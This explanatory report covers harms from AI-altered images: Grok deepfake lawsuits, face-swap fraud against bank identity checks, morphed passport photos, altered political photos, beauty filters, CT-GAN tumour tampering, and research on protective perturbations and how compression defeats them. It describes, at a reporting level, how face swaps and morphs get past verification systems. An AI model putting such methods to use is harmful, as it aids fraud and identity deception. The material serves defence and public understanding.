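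In the United States, Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the weak safeguards at Musk's companies "were not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a product that lagged its competitors. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* adds that X misled its users by assuring them their data and images would be safe. This argument may be easier to prove than a claim about each image, because it concerns what the company promised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, so California had apparently not sued SpaceX by then.

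Private plaintiffs have gone to court too. Vergnolle mentions a complaint that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails" and an accusation that it trained Grok on CSAM. The second would be far more serious if proved, but both were still allegations in December. SpaceX estimated the risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

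## What other harms come from altered faces and images?

A synthetic intimate image can hurt the person it shows even when nobody believes it is real. Most other harms from altered images depend on deceiving somebody, such as a bank, a border guard or a voter. Some of these harms appear in police and court cases, while others have so far appeared only in laboratories.

### Fraud with another person's face

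Banks that accept customers online usually ask for a photo of an identity card and a short video of the applicant. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) divides this check into two tests. Face verification compares the face in the video with the one on the card, and liveness detection looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. A live face swap can pass both. If the bank asks the applicant to turn their head, the criminal turns his own and the swapped face turns with it.

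The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's face check. He entered 23 accounts, stole 15,996 yuan, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

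Hong Kong police have reported several larger schemes. In an early one, a group used stolen identity cards to make up to 90 loan applications and used a face swap when a lender required facial recognition, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders granted four loans. Fox News reported that at least 20 of the applications used AI and that only one of those succeeded.

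A group arrested in April 2025 was much more successful. Police say its members used 21 lost identity cards to make 44 bank account applications, 30 of which succeeded. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hong Kong Syndicate Allegedly Used AI-Generated Facial Composites to Open Bank Accounts* (2025), the group used AI to merge a fraudster's face with the cardholder's in half of the successful applications, and simply put the fraudster's photo on the card in the other half.

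Half of the successes therefore did not require AI. An IT expert told the South China Morning Post that banks do not have every resident's face on record, so a false card and a matching selfie can satisfy the check. Police later arrested 22 people over a similar scheme and suspect them of laundering more than HK$190 million, the newspaper reported, though much of that money may have come from other crimes.

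The best-known fraud by video call also happened in Hong Kong. An employee of a multinational company received calls from people who appeared to be its senior officers and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$26 million), according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Police attributed the deception to deepfakes, a term that covers cloned voices and fully generated video as well as face swaps.

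National statistics don't separate these techniques either. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). But the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, which could mean a cloned voice or a fake profile. About $742 million of the losses involved cryptocurrency, so much of the total probably comes from investment scams. The figures could also be too low, since victims don't always know that a scammer used AI.

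Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested live face swaps in a laboratory. Six volunteers completed 36 video sessions as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face, while a checking system asked them for random gestures. The system missed two of the 72 swaps and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Rejecting one in nine genuine sessions would be a problem for a bank whose customers are mostly honest.

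### Why one passport photo can match two people

Face morphing blends photos of two or more people into one image that keeps part of each person's identity. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, the main danger is that two people can use one passport. The passport is genuine because an authority issued it to a real applicant who submitted a morphed photo.

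A morph of two faces can match both people because its face embedding can lie between theirs. Suppose Anna and Beth are unrelated and their embeddings are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. An ideal morph's embedding lies halfway between them, at 45° to each, so its similarity to either woman's original photo is cos 45°, or about 0.71.

A border gate compares the passport photo with a new photo, which lowers the score. Cheng and colleagues found that two genuine photos of the same person scored 0.677 on average. If the difference between Anna's two photos is unrelated to Beth's face, the morph scores about 0.71 × 0.677 = 0.48 against the new photo of Anna. The same calculation applies to Beth.

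| Passport photo | Score with Anna at the gate | Score with Beth at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.68 | 0 |
| Half Anna, half Beth | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 70% Anna, 30% Beth | 0.62 | 0.27 |

With an invented threshold of 0.35, the gate stops Beth if she uses Anna's ordinary passport, but it admits either woman if the passport photo is the even morph. Real morphing blends pictures rather than embeddings, so real scores won't follow this geometry exactly.

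A threshold of 0.5 would stop both women in this example, but also some honest travellers. Ngan and Grother note that ageing, injury and poor photo quality lower the score between two genuine photos of the same person. A passport photo can be ten years old, so the threshold has to allow for some difference, and a morph can then score high enough to pass.

Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial face recognition systems for a chapter of the *Handbook of Digital Face Manipulation and Detection* (Rathgeb, Tolosana and colleagues, 2022). They set each system to the threshold its maker recommended for accepting 0.1% of impostors, in line with European guidelines for border gates. They then compared each morph with photos of both people in it. The table shows the average success rate for the digital morphs.

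| Collection | Morphs | Morphs that fooled the systems |
|---|---|---|
| BIOLAB-1.0, with manual retouching | 80 | 95.0% |
| AMSL | 2,175 | 92.7% |
| MorphDB, with uneven blends | 100 | 62.7% |
| SOTAMD, with photos from simulated border gates | 2,045 | 55.4% |

The SOTAMD result is probably the most realistic of the four, because lighting at a gate differs from lighting in a studio. In that collection, evenly weighted blends succeeded 79.5% of the time and unevenly weighted ones 31.9%, which is consistent with the geometry.

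Morphing doesn't require generative AI. The chapter also reports a test in which morphs made conventionally, by aligning and blending two faces, fooled one face recognition system every time. Morphs from StyleGAN, a model that generates faces, fooled it 65% of the time, and morphs from a version designed to preserve identity fooled it 93 to 94% of the time.

In 2026 Ngan told a workshop that leading face recognition systems had become far less likely to miss genuine matches over seven years but were little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This makes sense, since a morph resembles both people. Ngan's agency hopes that systems that learn to tell twins apart will also reject morphs.

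People have used morphed passports outside the laboratory. According to Biometric Update, Slovenian police reported more than 40 cases in 2021 in which a professional service supplied Slovenian passports to Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that European border inspectors have found over 1,000 morphed passports. Ngan and Grother say nobody knows how common they are, and note that traditional border checks, rather than morph detectors, uncovered the known cases.

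Authorities can also keep morphs out of passports by controlling how they receive photos. Germany adopted a law that requires passport applicants to have their photo taken at the passport office or submitted digitally by a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*.

### Altered photos in politics and news

On 22 January 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had protested against immigration enforcement at a Minnesota church. Armstrong's face was calm and expressionless, according to SpaceDaily's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). The White House then posted a realistic altered version that showed her crying.

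StarGAN can also make this kind of attribute edit, but it probably wasn't used here. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's watermark check initially flagged the picture, which suggests a Google model if the result was correct. IBTimes UK also reported, in *The White House Got Caught Photoshopping Tears Onto An Activist's Face*, that the edit darkened Armstrong's skin, but the other reports on the case cited here mention only the tears.

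The White House didn't disclose the change. Its deputy communications director later acknowledged it indirectly in a post, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The arrest was real, so confirming it would not have exposed the fake. Readers had to compare the altered photo with the original to see that the crying was false. The original was easy to find because a cabinet member had just posted it. If someone alters a private person's photo in the same way, that person may have no public original to point to.

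Such edits can change beliefs, according to some experimental evidence. In a 2007 study, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed Italian volunteers either original or doctored photos of two well-known protests. Volunteers who saw the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest with an added crowd estimated that more people had taken part. Those who saw a more threatening version of a 2003 peace march in Rome remembered it as more violent and felt less inclined to join future protests. The study measured immediate reactions, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether a correction would remove it.

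Convincing fakes can also help people deny real evidence, because the more the public knows about them, the easier it is to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. For example, a politician photographed taking a bribe can say that the photo is AI-generated.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. The false claim raised support when participants read about the scandal, but not when they saw it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so video may now offer less protection against such claims. They also compared only text with video, so the effect on still photos is uncertain.

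The Armstrong case could add to the liar's dividend, because people who know an official account posted an unlabeled altered photo have reason to doubt its genuine photos. Fortune (2026) reported alarm that the administration was making it harder to tell real from fake.

### Filters, ethnicity and self-image

People who alter their own faces can also be harmed, though less obviously, when an app changes more than they intended. In 2017 the face-editing app FaceApp released a "hot" filter that was supposed to make users more attractive but also lightened their skin. The company's founder apologised and blamed biased training data. Later that year FaceApp introduced filters that changed a user's apparent ethnicity to Black, Asian, Indian or Caucasian, and withdrew them within about a day after widespread criticism.

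The "hot" filter linked attractiveness to light skin with no notice to the user, a problem that a more accurate model would fix. Greater accuracy would not fix the ethnicity filters, which did what their names described but reduced ethnicity to a few facial features that anyone could put on for fun.

*Editing Self-Image*, a review article in a computing magazine, discusses how such tools might affect how people see themselves. One editing system it describes moves facial features towards proportions that people had rated as more attractive, which can produce a face that no surgery could. Some camera apps apply edits like this by default, so the user sees the adjusted face first. The review cites an argument that users then compare themselves with an idealised version of their own face instead of with a celebrity. For example, a user can see how much smaller the software makes her chin, even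 if she had never thought about her chin before.

Plastic surgeons have reported patients who want to look like their filtered photos, a desire some call "Snapchat dysmorphia". In a 2017 survey, 55% of facial plastic surgeons said they had patients who wanted surgery to look better in selfies. This figure doesn't show how common such patients are, because it counts every surgeon who had at least one. It also doesn't show that filters caused the wish for surgery, since people who already dislike their appearance may use filters more. A trial that randomly assigned people to use filters or not would be better evidence.

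The review also describes possible benefits. Digital make-up may give people confidence, and young people can try out hairstyles at little risk. Changing their apparent age could help users avoid prejudice, since younger raters in one study judged older workers less qualified. But the same edit can mislead someone on a dating site, where people already lie about their age.

### Medical scans, satellite images and damage claims

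In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Both networks build on pix2pix, software by Isola and colleagues. Mirsky's team also tried CycleGAN, but it couldn't add realistic tumours.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each examined 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The table counts each radiologist's diagnosis of each patient separately.

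| Scan | Number of scans | Diagnoses of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 30 | 89 of 90 |
| Tumours removed | 30 | 9 of 90 |
| Real tumours, unaltered | 10 | 29 of 30 |
| Healthy, unaltered | 10 | 0 of 30 |

The radiologists were very accurate on genuine scans and almost always wrong on altered ones. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. An AI screening model did no better overall. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed.

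Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's introduction, though its results section gives the attack's success rates as 70% and 90%. Either way, the warning helped somewhat with added tumours and hardly at all with removed ones. The radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for fakes, which could delay treatment for a patient who really has cancer.

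The networks made the fakes clearly harder to detect. When the researchers simply pasted images of real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also mistook three of ten authentic scans for fakes.

In a security test, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network to find out whether an intruder could do so in practice. The test makes the danger more than theoretical, though it was not an attack on a patient. A real attacker would also have to overcome any follow-up tests that contradict the scan. Mirsky and colleagues point out that some attackers wouldn't need to, because a false diagnosis might be enough to frighten a political candidate into withdrawing.

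Image translation can also alter satellite images. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues used CycleGAN to give a neighbourhood of Tacoma, in the US state of Washington, the appearance of Seattle or Beijing. The fake images kept the street layout but showed different buildings and vegetation. Someone could use the same method to add nonexistent buildings to images of a real place. The researchers made the fakes to warn about the problem, so they are a laboratory demonstration, like the altered CT scans.

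Altering photos to show damage takes far less expertise. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Airbnb host in Manhattan had accused a guest of causing more than £12,000 of damage. The guest noticed that two photos of the same cracked table didn't match and said that somebody had manipulated them. Airbnb at first told her to pay more than £5,000, but after the newspaper asked about the case, it accepted her appeal, apologised and refunded her stay. She could challenge the claim because the host had sent two inconsistent photos, and a single convincing one would have been harder to dispute.

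## How can a photo be protected against editing?

People usually learn about an altered picture of themselves only after somebody has made it, so some researchers want to change the photo before its owner shares it. A protective perturbation is a change too faint for people to notice, designed to visibly ruin an editing model's output. Anna would run her beach photo through a program and post the result, which would look the same to her friends. A stranger who gave that photo to an editing model would get a badly distorted picture. Some papers call these changes adversarial watermarks, but ordinary watermarks only help people identify an AI image afterwards.

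### Why a faint change can ruin an edit

The idea comes from research on classifiers, networks that sort images into categories. By 2014 researchers had found that an imperceptible change to a photo could make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) adapted the technique to face editors that take a label, such as StarGAN. At about the same time, *Disrupting Image Translation Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, 2020) applied it to models without labels, such as CycleGAN. Chu and colleagues had already shown that CycleGAN could store a whole photo in a pattern too faint to see, so these generators respond to details that people miss.

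Faint changes can have a large effect because a photo contains so many numbers. A colour photo of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them. Suppose, to simplify, that one number in the output is a weighted sum of all these inputs, with weights of 0.0001 or −0.0001. If a program changes every input by 0.05 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the output typically moves by about 0.002. If the program instead raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all the effects add up:

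196,608 × 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.98

On StarGAN's scale from −1 to 1, that is nearly half the full range. Real editing models behave roughly like a weighted sum for very small changes, though they are more complicated.

### Computing the perturbation

Ruiz and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise *L*(*G*(*x* + *η*), *r*), subject to ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is Anna's photo, *η* is the perturbation and *G* is the editor. *L* measures the distance between the editor's output and a reference picture *r*, which is normally *G*(*x*), the edit of the unprotected photo. The perturbation should therefore push the output as far as possible from that edit. The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the photo, and *ε* is the limit on that change.

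The one-step method calculates the gradient of *L*, which gives a slope for every number in the photo. A positive slope means that raising the number slightly would increase the distortion. The method then changes every number by the full amount allowed:

*η* = *ε* × sign(gradient of *L*)

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ignores how steep the slope is. (If *r* is *G*(*x*), the distance is zero at the start and so is the slope, so the program first has to change the photo a little at random.)

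A slope measured at the original photo is reliable only close to it. The iterative method therefore takes small steps of size *a* and measures the slopes again after each one:

new photo = clip(current photo + *a* × sign(gradient of *L*))

If a step takes a number past the limit, the clip operation moves it back to the limit. Ruiz and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with *ε* = 0.05. With these settings, a number in Anna's photo that starts at 0.20 can move between 0.15 and 0.25, so five steps in one direction take it to the limit. If its slope later changes sign, the next steps move it back, which the one-step method can't do. On StarGAN, the iterative method raised the mean squared difference between the normal and the disrupted output from 0.332 to 1.525.

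A change of 0.05 may shift each colour value in Anna's photo by about 6 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see in most photos but might show in a smooth area such as a clear sky. This is based on a scale from −1 to 1 (0.05 ÷ 2 × 255 ≈ 6.4). Ruiz and colleagues don't state their scale, but they built their code on StarGAN's, which uses −1 to 1. Their results also rule out a scale from 0 to 1, because iteratively disrupted StarGAN outputs differed from the normal ones by 1.134 per colour value on average, and values on that scale can't differ by more than 1.

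The reference *r* can also be another picture, and the program then moves the output towards it. Ruiz and colleagues tried to turn StarGAN's output into a black image, a white image or random noise, but none of these distorted it nearly as much as moving it away from the normal edit. The target can also be Anna's original photo, so that the editor returns it unchanged. She might prefer this, because the stranger would get no new picture of her.

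### When the protector doesn't know the edit

StarGAN's output depends on both the photo and a label *c*. Anna can't know whether a stranger will choose "blond", "old" or "male", and a perturbation that ruins one edit may not ruin another. Ruiz and colleagues propose two ways to cover all the labels.

The first method adds up the distortion over every label and follows the gradient of the total. The second cycles through the labels, using "blond" for the first step, "old" for the second and so on, then starting again. Cycling takes less computation because each step needs only one gradient calculation, instead of one for each label.

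Summing and cycling can also change the photo in different ways. Suppose that the slopes for one number in the photo stay fixed at +5 for "blond", −1 for "old" and −1 for "male", although in practice slopes usually change from step to step. The sum is +3, so summing raises the number. Cycling raises it once and lowers it twice, so it ends up lower, because each label moves the number by the same amount however steep its slope is. Summing can therefore favour the edits that are easiest to ruin.

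Ruiz and colleagues tested the two methods on GANimation, a model that changes facial expressions, but reported no such comparison for StarGAN. A perturbation computed for the wrong expression disrupted 45.7% of edits. Summing raised this to 53.8% and cycling to 75.6%. A perturbation computed for the correct expression disrupted 68.7%, less than cycling did, and the researchers didn't explain why.

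The methods ranked differently when the aim was to make the editor return the photo unchanged. Without protection, the edit changed the photo by a mean squared difference of 0.0215. Cycling reduced this to 0.00008 and summing to 0.00002, so neither method is better for every purpose. Even a perturbation computed for the wrong expression reduced the change to 0.0003. Guessing the edit correctly may therefore matter less for blocking it than for distorting it.

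### What the 2020 tests found

Ruiz and colleagues counted an edit as disrupted if the mean squared difference, which they call *L*², was at least 0.05. The table shows the share of outputs disrupted, with *ε* = 0.05 unless noted otherwise.

| Editor | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, five face attributes | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation, *ε* = 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% |
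| pix2pixHD, street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photos to Monet-style paintings | 22% | 100% |

The StarGAN result covers 250 edits, changing five attributes on each of 50 CelebA faces. The researchers apparently computed a separate perturbation for each edit, with full access to the model and knowing which attribute would be changed. The 100% therefore shows that StarGAN is very easy to disrupt under ideal conditions. It doesn't show that one protected photo would resist all five edits, although later work suggests this is possible.

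GANimation was harder to disrupt, probably because it generates new colours together with a mask that marks which parts of the photo to replace, and keeps the rest of the original. A perturbation can therefore ruin the mouth but leave most of the picture intact. Doubling *ε* to 0.1 solved much of this problem, but also allows changes of about 13 brightness levels, which are easier to see.

Someone who wants to edit a protected photo can also blur it first. Ruiz and colleagues found that even light blurring could make a perturbation useless if they hadn't planned for it. When they knew the exact blur and accounted for it in calculating the perturbation, they still disrupted 89.6% of StarGAN edits. That fell to 36.8% when they also retrained StarGAN to resist perturbations. When they didn't know the blur, they cycled through several kinds, as they had with unknown labels, and this restored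 much of the protection.

### Does a disrupted edit protect the person?

The threshold of 0.05 comes from a series of example pictures in which, according to Ruiz and colleagues, distortions at that level are "very noticeable". If the difference is spread evenly over the picture, 0.05 corresponds to about 28 brightness levels per number, which most people would see. But the measure is an average over the whole picture, so it doesn't show where the damage is. The average is also 0.05 if 5% of the picture differs by 1, half the full range, and the rest doesn't differ at all, whether that 5% is Anna's eyes and mouth or a patch of sea behind her.

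Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, found a case of the second kind. When they disrupted StyleCLIP, which edits faces from typed requests, *L*² was high although little had changed apart from the background. The opposite error occurs with small edits. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, show a failed attempt to add glasses to a face. The area around the eyes was clearly wrong, but the rest of the picture was undamaged and kept the average below 0.05, so the test counted the protection as a failure. The same problem may partly explain GANimation's low score.

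Huang and colleagues therefore measure the difference only where the normal edit would have changed the photo substantially. This works better for glasses. But when the edit changes hair colour, most of the measured area is hair, so a picture can pass the test even if Anna's face is still clear.

A pixel measure also can't show whether the person is still recognisable. When Shim and Yoon tested their method on the face-swapping program SimSwap, the average *L*² was only 0.013. But the identity distance between the normal and disrupted swaps was 0.96, so the output no longer looked like the person in the photo. Ruiz and colleagues' threshold would class most of these disruptions as failures, though they succeed in the way that matters most to the victim. The *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* found a similar mismatch on StarGAN. Ruiz and colleagues' method changed the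 pixels more than 50 times as much as NullSwap, which targets identity, but changed the person's apparent identity less.

Another problem is how success is defined. Ruiz and colleagues want an observer to notice that the image has been altered and to distrust it. That would help against a fake news photo, but less against a synthetic intimate image, because a distorted nude that is still recognisable as Anna could hurt her even if nobody believes it. The person who made it can also see that the edit failed and try another tool. A threshold for protecting people would have to be based on whether viewers still recognise them and whether the harmful content is still visible. None of these studies asked viewers about either, so their success rates are best read as rates of technical disruption.

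### One perturbation for every face

Ruiz and colleagues' method needs a new calculation for every photo and every editor. Huang and colleagues computed a single perturbation that anyone can add to any face photo, and designed it to work against four editors at once. Anna could use it to protect her whole photo album almost instantly, without running any of the editors.

They used 128 faces and had full access to all four models. The main difficulty is that different faces and different editors call for different changes, and the method deals with this in three ways:

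1. For each editor, it averages the directions that a batch of 64 faces calls for. If 48 faces require a number to go up and 16 require it to go down, the average is (48 − 16) ÷ 64 = 0.5. If the faces are evenly split, the average is 0. What remains is a pattern that suits faces in general.
2. It combines the editors one after another. The new shared perturbation is *α* times the old one plus (1 − *α*) times the one for the current editor, where *α* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
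3. It searches for a suitable step size for each editor. The sign function discards the steepness of the slopes, so the step size largely determines how much influence each editor has. A search program tries up to 1,000 combinations, using earlier results to choose the next one.

The basic iterative method, adapted to produce one perturbation for all faces, disrupted 84.5% of StarGAN edits but only 1.5% of edits by AttGAN and 0.1% by HiSD, another face editor. Averaging and combining without the step-size search disrupted 82.5% of AttGAN edits, but only 27% of StarGAN edits and 0% of HiSD edits. Only the full method, which includes the search, worked on all four editors.

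Huang and colleagues tested it on 19,962 CelebA photos, using their own measure with the same threshold of 0.05. They also ran the edited faces through a liveness detector, and the last two columns show how many the detector accepted as real with more than 99% confidence.

| Editor | Edits disrupted | Accepted as real, unprotected photo | Accepted as real, protected photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 66.3% | 20.6% |
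| AGGAN | 99.88% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| AttGAN | 87.08% | 55.1% | 28.1% |
| HiSD | 99.87% | 63.3% | 3.9% |

The results are impressive for a pattern made from so few faces. The pattern worked about as well on a second photo collection, so it isn't specific to CelebA. It also worked when the attribute to be edited was unknown. There were five possible attributes for StarGAN and AGGAN, and up to fourteen for AttGAN.

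The AGGAN row also shows that an edit can pass the threshold without being ruined. Nearly every edit counted as disrupted by the pixel measure, yet the detector still classified more than half of them as real faces, only about ten percentage points fewer than without protection. A detector isn't a human viewer, but many of these edits were evidently far from ruined.

"Cross-model" in the method's name also refers only to the four editors that Huang and colleagues used to compute the perturbation. The table has no results for a fifth. Anyone who obtains the shared perturbation can also subtract it from a protected photo.

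### Protecting a photo without access to the model

The methods described so far are white-box, meaning they need the editor's parameters to calculate gradients. This is realistic for open-weight models, which the protector can download just as the abuser can. But a commercial website normally keeps its model private, and Anna can't know which tool a stranger will use. Researchers have tried three ways around these problems.

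One way to protect a photo is to send photos to the editing model and learn from the outputs. A simple search changes the photo slightly, checks whether the output gets worse, and keeps the change if it does. Otherwise it tries the opposite change. This needs no gradients, but it takes many queries. The method in *Attack As the Best Defense* (2021) needed tens of thousands per photo, according to *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* by Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues.

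Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, reduced the number of queries by reusing perturbations found for other photos. They found perturbations for a few photos by simple search, then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in data, to extract what these had in common. For each new photo, the program tried the common patterns first and went back to changing individual numbers only when the patterns stopped helping. On StarGAN this took an average of 313 queries for one photo and one attribute, compared with 444 for the simple search, and both methods disrupted every edit as judged by the 0.05 threshold. On GANimation it took 393 queries instead of 551.

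The preparation for StarGAN took another 16,147 queries. The method saves 131 queries per edit, so it takes about 124 edits to make up for the preparation. It would therefore suit a service with many users better than one person with one photo. A version published in 2023 used a different search for the preparation and cut the averages to 136 queries for StarGAN and 231 for GANimation.

Even 136 queries may be too many in practice. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the company behind an editor could notice the repeated requests and block them. The cheapest plans on the nudification websites that Gibson and colleagues examined averaged $0.31 per image, so 136 queries would cost about $42. Anna or a service acting for her would also have to upload her photo repeatedly to the site she fears and receive the fake images it produced. Ruiz and colleagues present their work as a response to such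 tools, but they tested it only on faces produced by StarGAN and GANimation.

Another approach, used in *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation* (2021), is to train a substitute model that imitates the private one and compute the perturbation on the substitute. Ruiz and colleagues object that the protector must know roughly what kind of model and edit to imitate, and needs tens of thousands of labelled photos similar to the private model's training photos.

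The third approach is to compute a perturbation for several known models and hope that it transfers to an unknown one. Shim and Yoon did this in a way that also deals with typed requests. Summing over labels works for StarGAN's five attributes, but nobody can sum over every sentence a user might type. They point out that many editors first convert the photo into a compact code and only then apply the request. Their method therefore ignores the finished picture and moves the code *E*(*x*) as far as possible from its normal value:

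maximise *L*(*E*(*x* + *η*), *E*(*x*)), subject to ‖*η*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

This formula doesn't include the request, so the protector doesn't have to guess it. The calculation was also about 46 times faster than one based on finished pictures, because the program doesn't generate any.

Shim and Yoon tested both kinds of perturbation on four known models, using requests and other inputs that were not part of the calculation. They counted an edit as disrupted if it passed a threshold for pixels, identity or general visual similarity. Their method disrupted 87.5% of edits on average, compared with 84.7% for the older approach. It did much better on SimSwap (99.6% against 67.4%) and much worse on Diffusion Autoencoders, a diffusion-based editor (63.2% against 88.6%). Moving the code can therefore save time but give weaker protection, depending on the model.

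They then tried the same perturbations on StarGAN, which they hadn't used in the calculation. The average *L*² was 0.041, compared with 0.021 for random noise of the same strength, so the perturbations transferred to some extent, but this was still below the threshold of 0.05. With full access to StarGAN, Ruiz and colleagues had reached 1.525 under the same limit on visible change, about 37 times as much.

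## Do protected photos stay protected in practice?

In most of the tests described so far, the protector knew which editor would be used, and the protected file reached it unchanged. In practice, a website may compress and shrink Anna's photo before anyone copies it, and the stranger chooses the editor. Baek and colleagues tested seven defences on eight generators under conditions closer to these. Three of the generators are attribute editors, including StarGAN, and the other five swap faces.

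Five of the defences use white-box access to the generator. PGD is the plain iterative method. The version by Ruiz and colleagues allows for blurring, and DF-RAP allows for JPEG compression. Anti-Forgery changes a photo's colours but not its brightness. Latent Attack shifts the compact code that the generator computes from the photo, as Shim and Yoon's method does. The other two defences, SCOL and NullSwap, need no access to the generator. Each trains a network that redraws the photo so that the person's identity is harder to extract.

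### How the benchmark measures protection

Baek and colleagues use three scores to compare the edit of the protected photo with the edit of the unprotected one. The first is the mean squared pixel difference, which earlier studies also used. The second, LPIPS, uses a neural network to measure visual difference and agrees better with human judgement. The third, BRISQUE, rates the visible flaws in a single picture.

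Identity is harder to measure, because an editor can change a face even when nobody has protected the photo. The benchmark therefore introduces a calibrated identity ratio:

ratio = 1 − (identity distance of the normal edit ÷ identity distance of the protected edit)

Both distances are measured from the original photo. If an editor's normal blond version of Anna has a distance of 0.36 and protection raises this to 0.72, the ratio is 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.5. A cruder editor might reach 0.60 without protection and 0.72 with it, which gives a ratio of only 0.17. The two final faces are equally unlike Anna, but most of the cruder editor's distance was already there without protection.

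The ratio measures how much a defence contributed, but it doesn't show whether Anna is still recognisable. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 also gives a ratio of 0.5, even though face recognition software would easily match both of those faces to her.

Robustness is the disruption left after compression or blurring, divided by the disruption beforehand. Transfer efficiency is the disruption from a perturbation made for another generator, divided by the disruption from one made for the generator under test. The benchmark caps both ratios at 1 and averages them over all its measures.

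These averages overstate how well the defences work. PGD has an average robustness of 0.70 on StarGAN, although JPEG compression at quality 70 removed 99.8% of its effect on the pixels. The average is high partly because it covers eight kinds of processing, some of which, such as very faint noise, hardly alter the photo. It is also high because BRISQUE detects some flaws even in normal edits. After compression, the BRISQUE score for the StarGAN edits fell from 36.5 to 17.4, so this measure alone contributed a robustness of 0.48 when the edits had almost returned to normal.

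### StarGAN and newer generators

The separate results are more informative. This table shows the mean squared difference between StarGAN's normal and disrupted edits. Ruiz and colleagues set the threshold for a successful disruption at 0.05.

| Defence | No processing | After JPEG, quality 70 | After strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 1.618 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| PGD | 1.372 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
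| Ruiz and colleagues | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.317 |
| DF-RAP | 0.269 | 0.114 | 0.019 |
| Latent Attack | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| SCOL | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| NullSwap | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The two strongest defences lost nearly everything to ordinary compression. Allowing for a kind of processing in advance helped against that kind: DF-RAP did best after JPEG, and the method of Ruiz and colleagues did best after blurring. But both started from a much lower level than PGD, and DF-RAP failed after strong blur. (A lighter blur left almost every figure the same to four decimal places, so that setting probably barely changed the photos.)

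SCOL's stability comes with changes to the photo that Anna's friends would notice. Its protected photos typically differ from the originals by about 32 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 5 for PGD.

The identity ratio ranks the defences differently. Each cell here shows the ratio before and after JPEG compression at quality 70.

| Generator | PGD | Latent Attack | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
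| StarGAN (2018) | 0.38 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.28 |
| SimSwap (2020) | 0.44 → 0.04 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| DiffAE (2022) | 0.12 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DiffFace (2025) | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.57 |

NullSwap seems to be the exception that survives compression, but its scores may overstate the protection. It alters a photo so that face recognition software no longer recognises the person, and the ratio is also measured with face recognition software. StarGAN uses no such software, and NullSwap changed StarGAN's edits by only about 9 brightness levels, so a human viewer would probably still recognise Anna. The method makes more sense against face-swapping models such as SimSwap, which may draw somebody else's face if the embedding is wrong.

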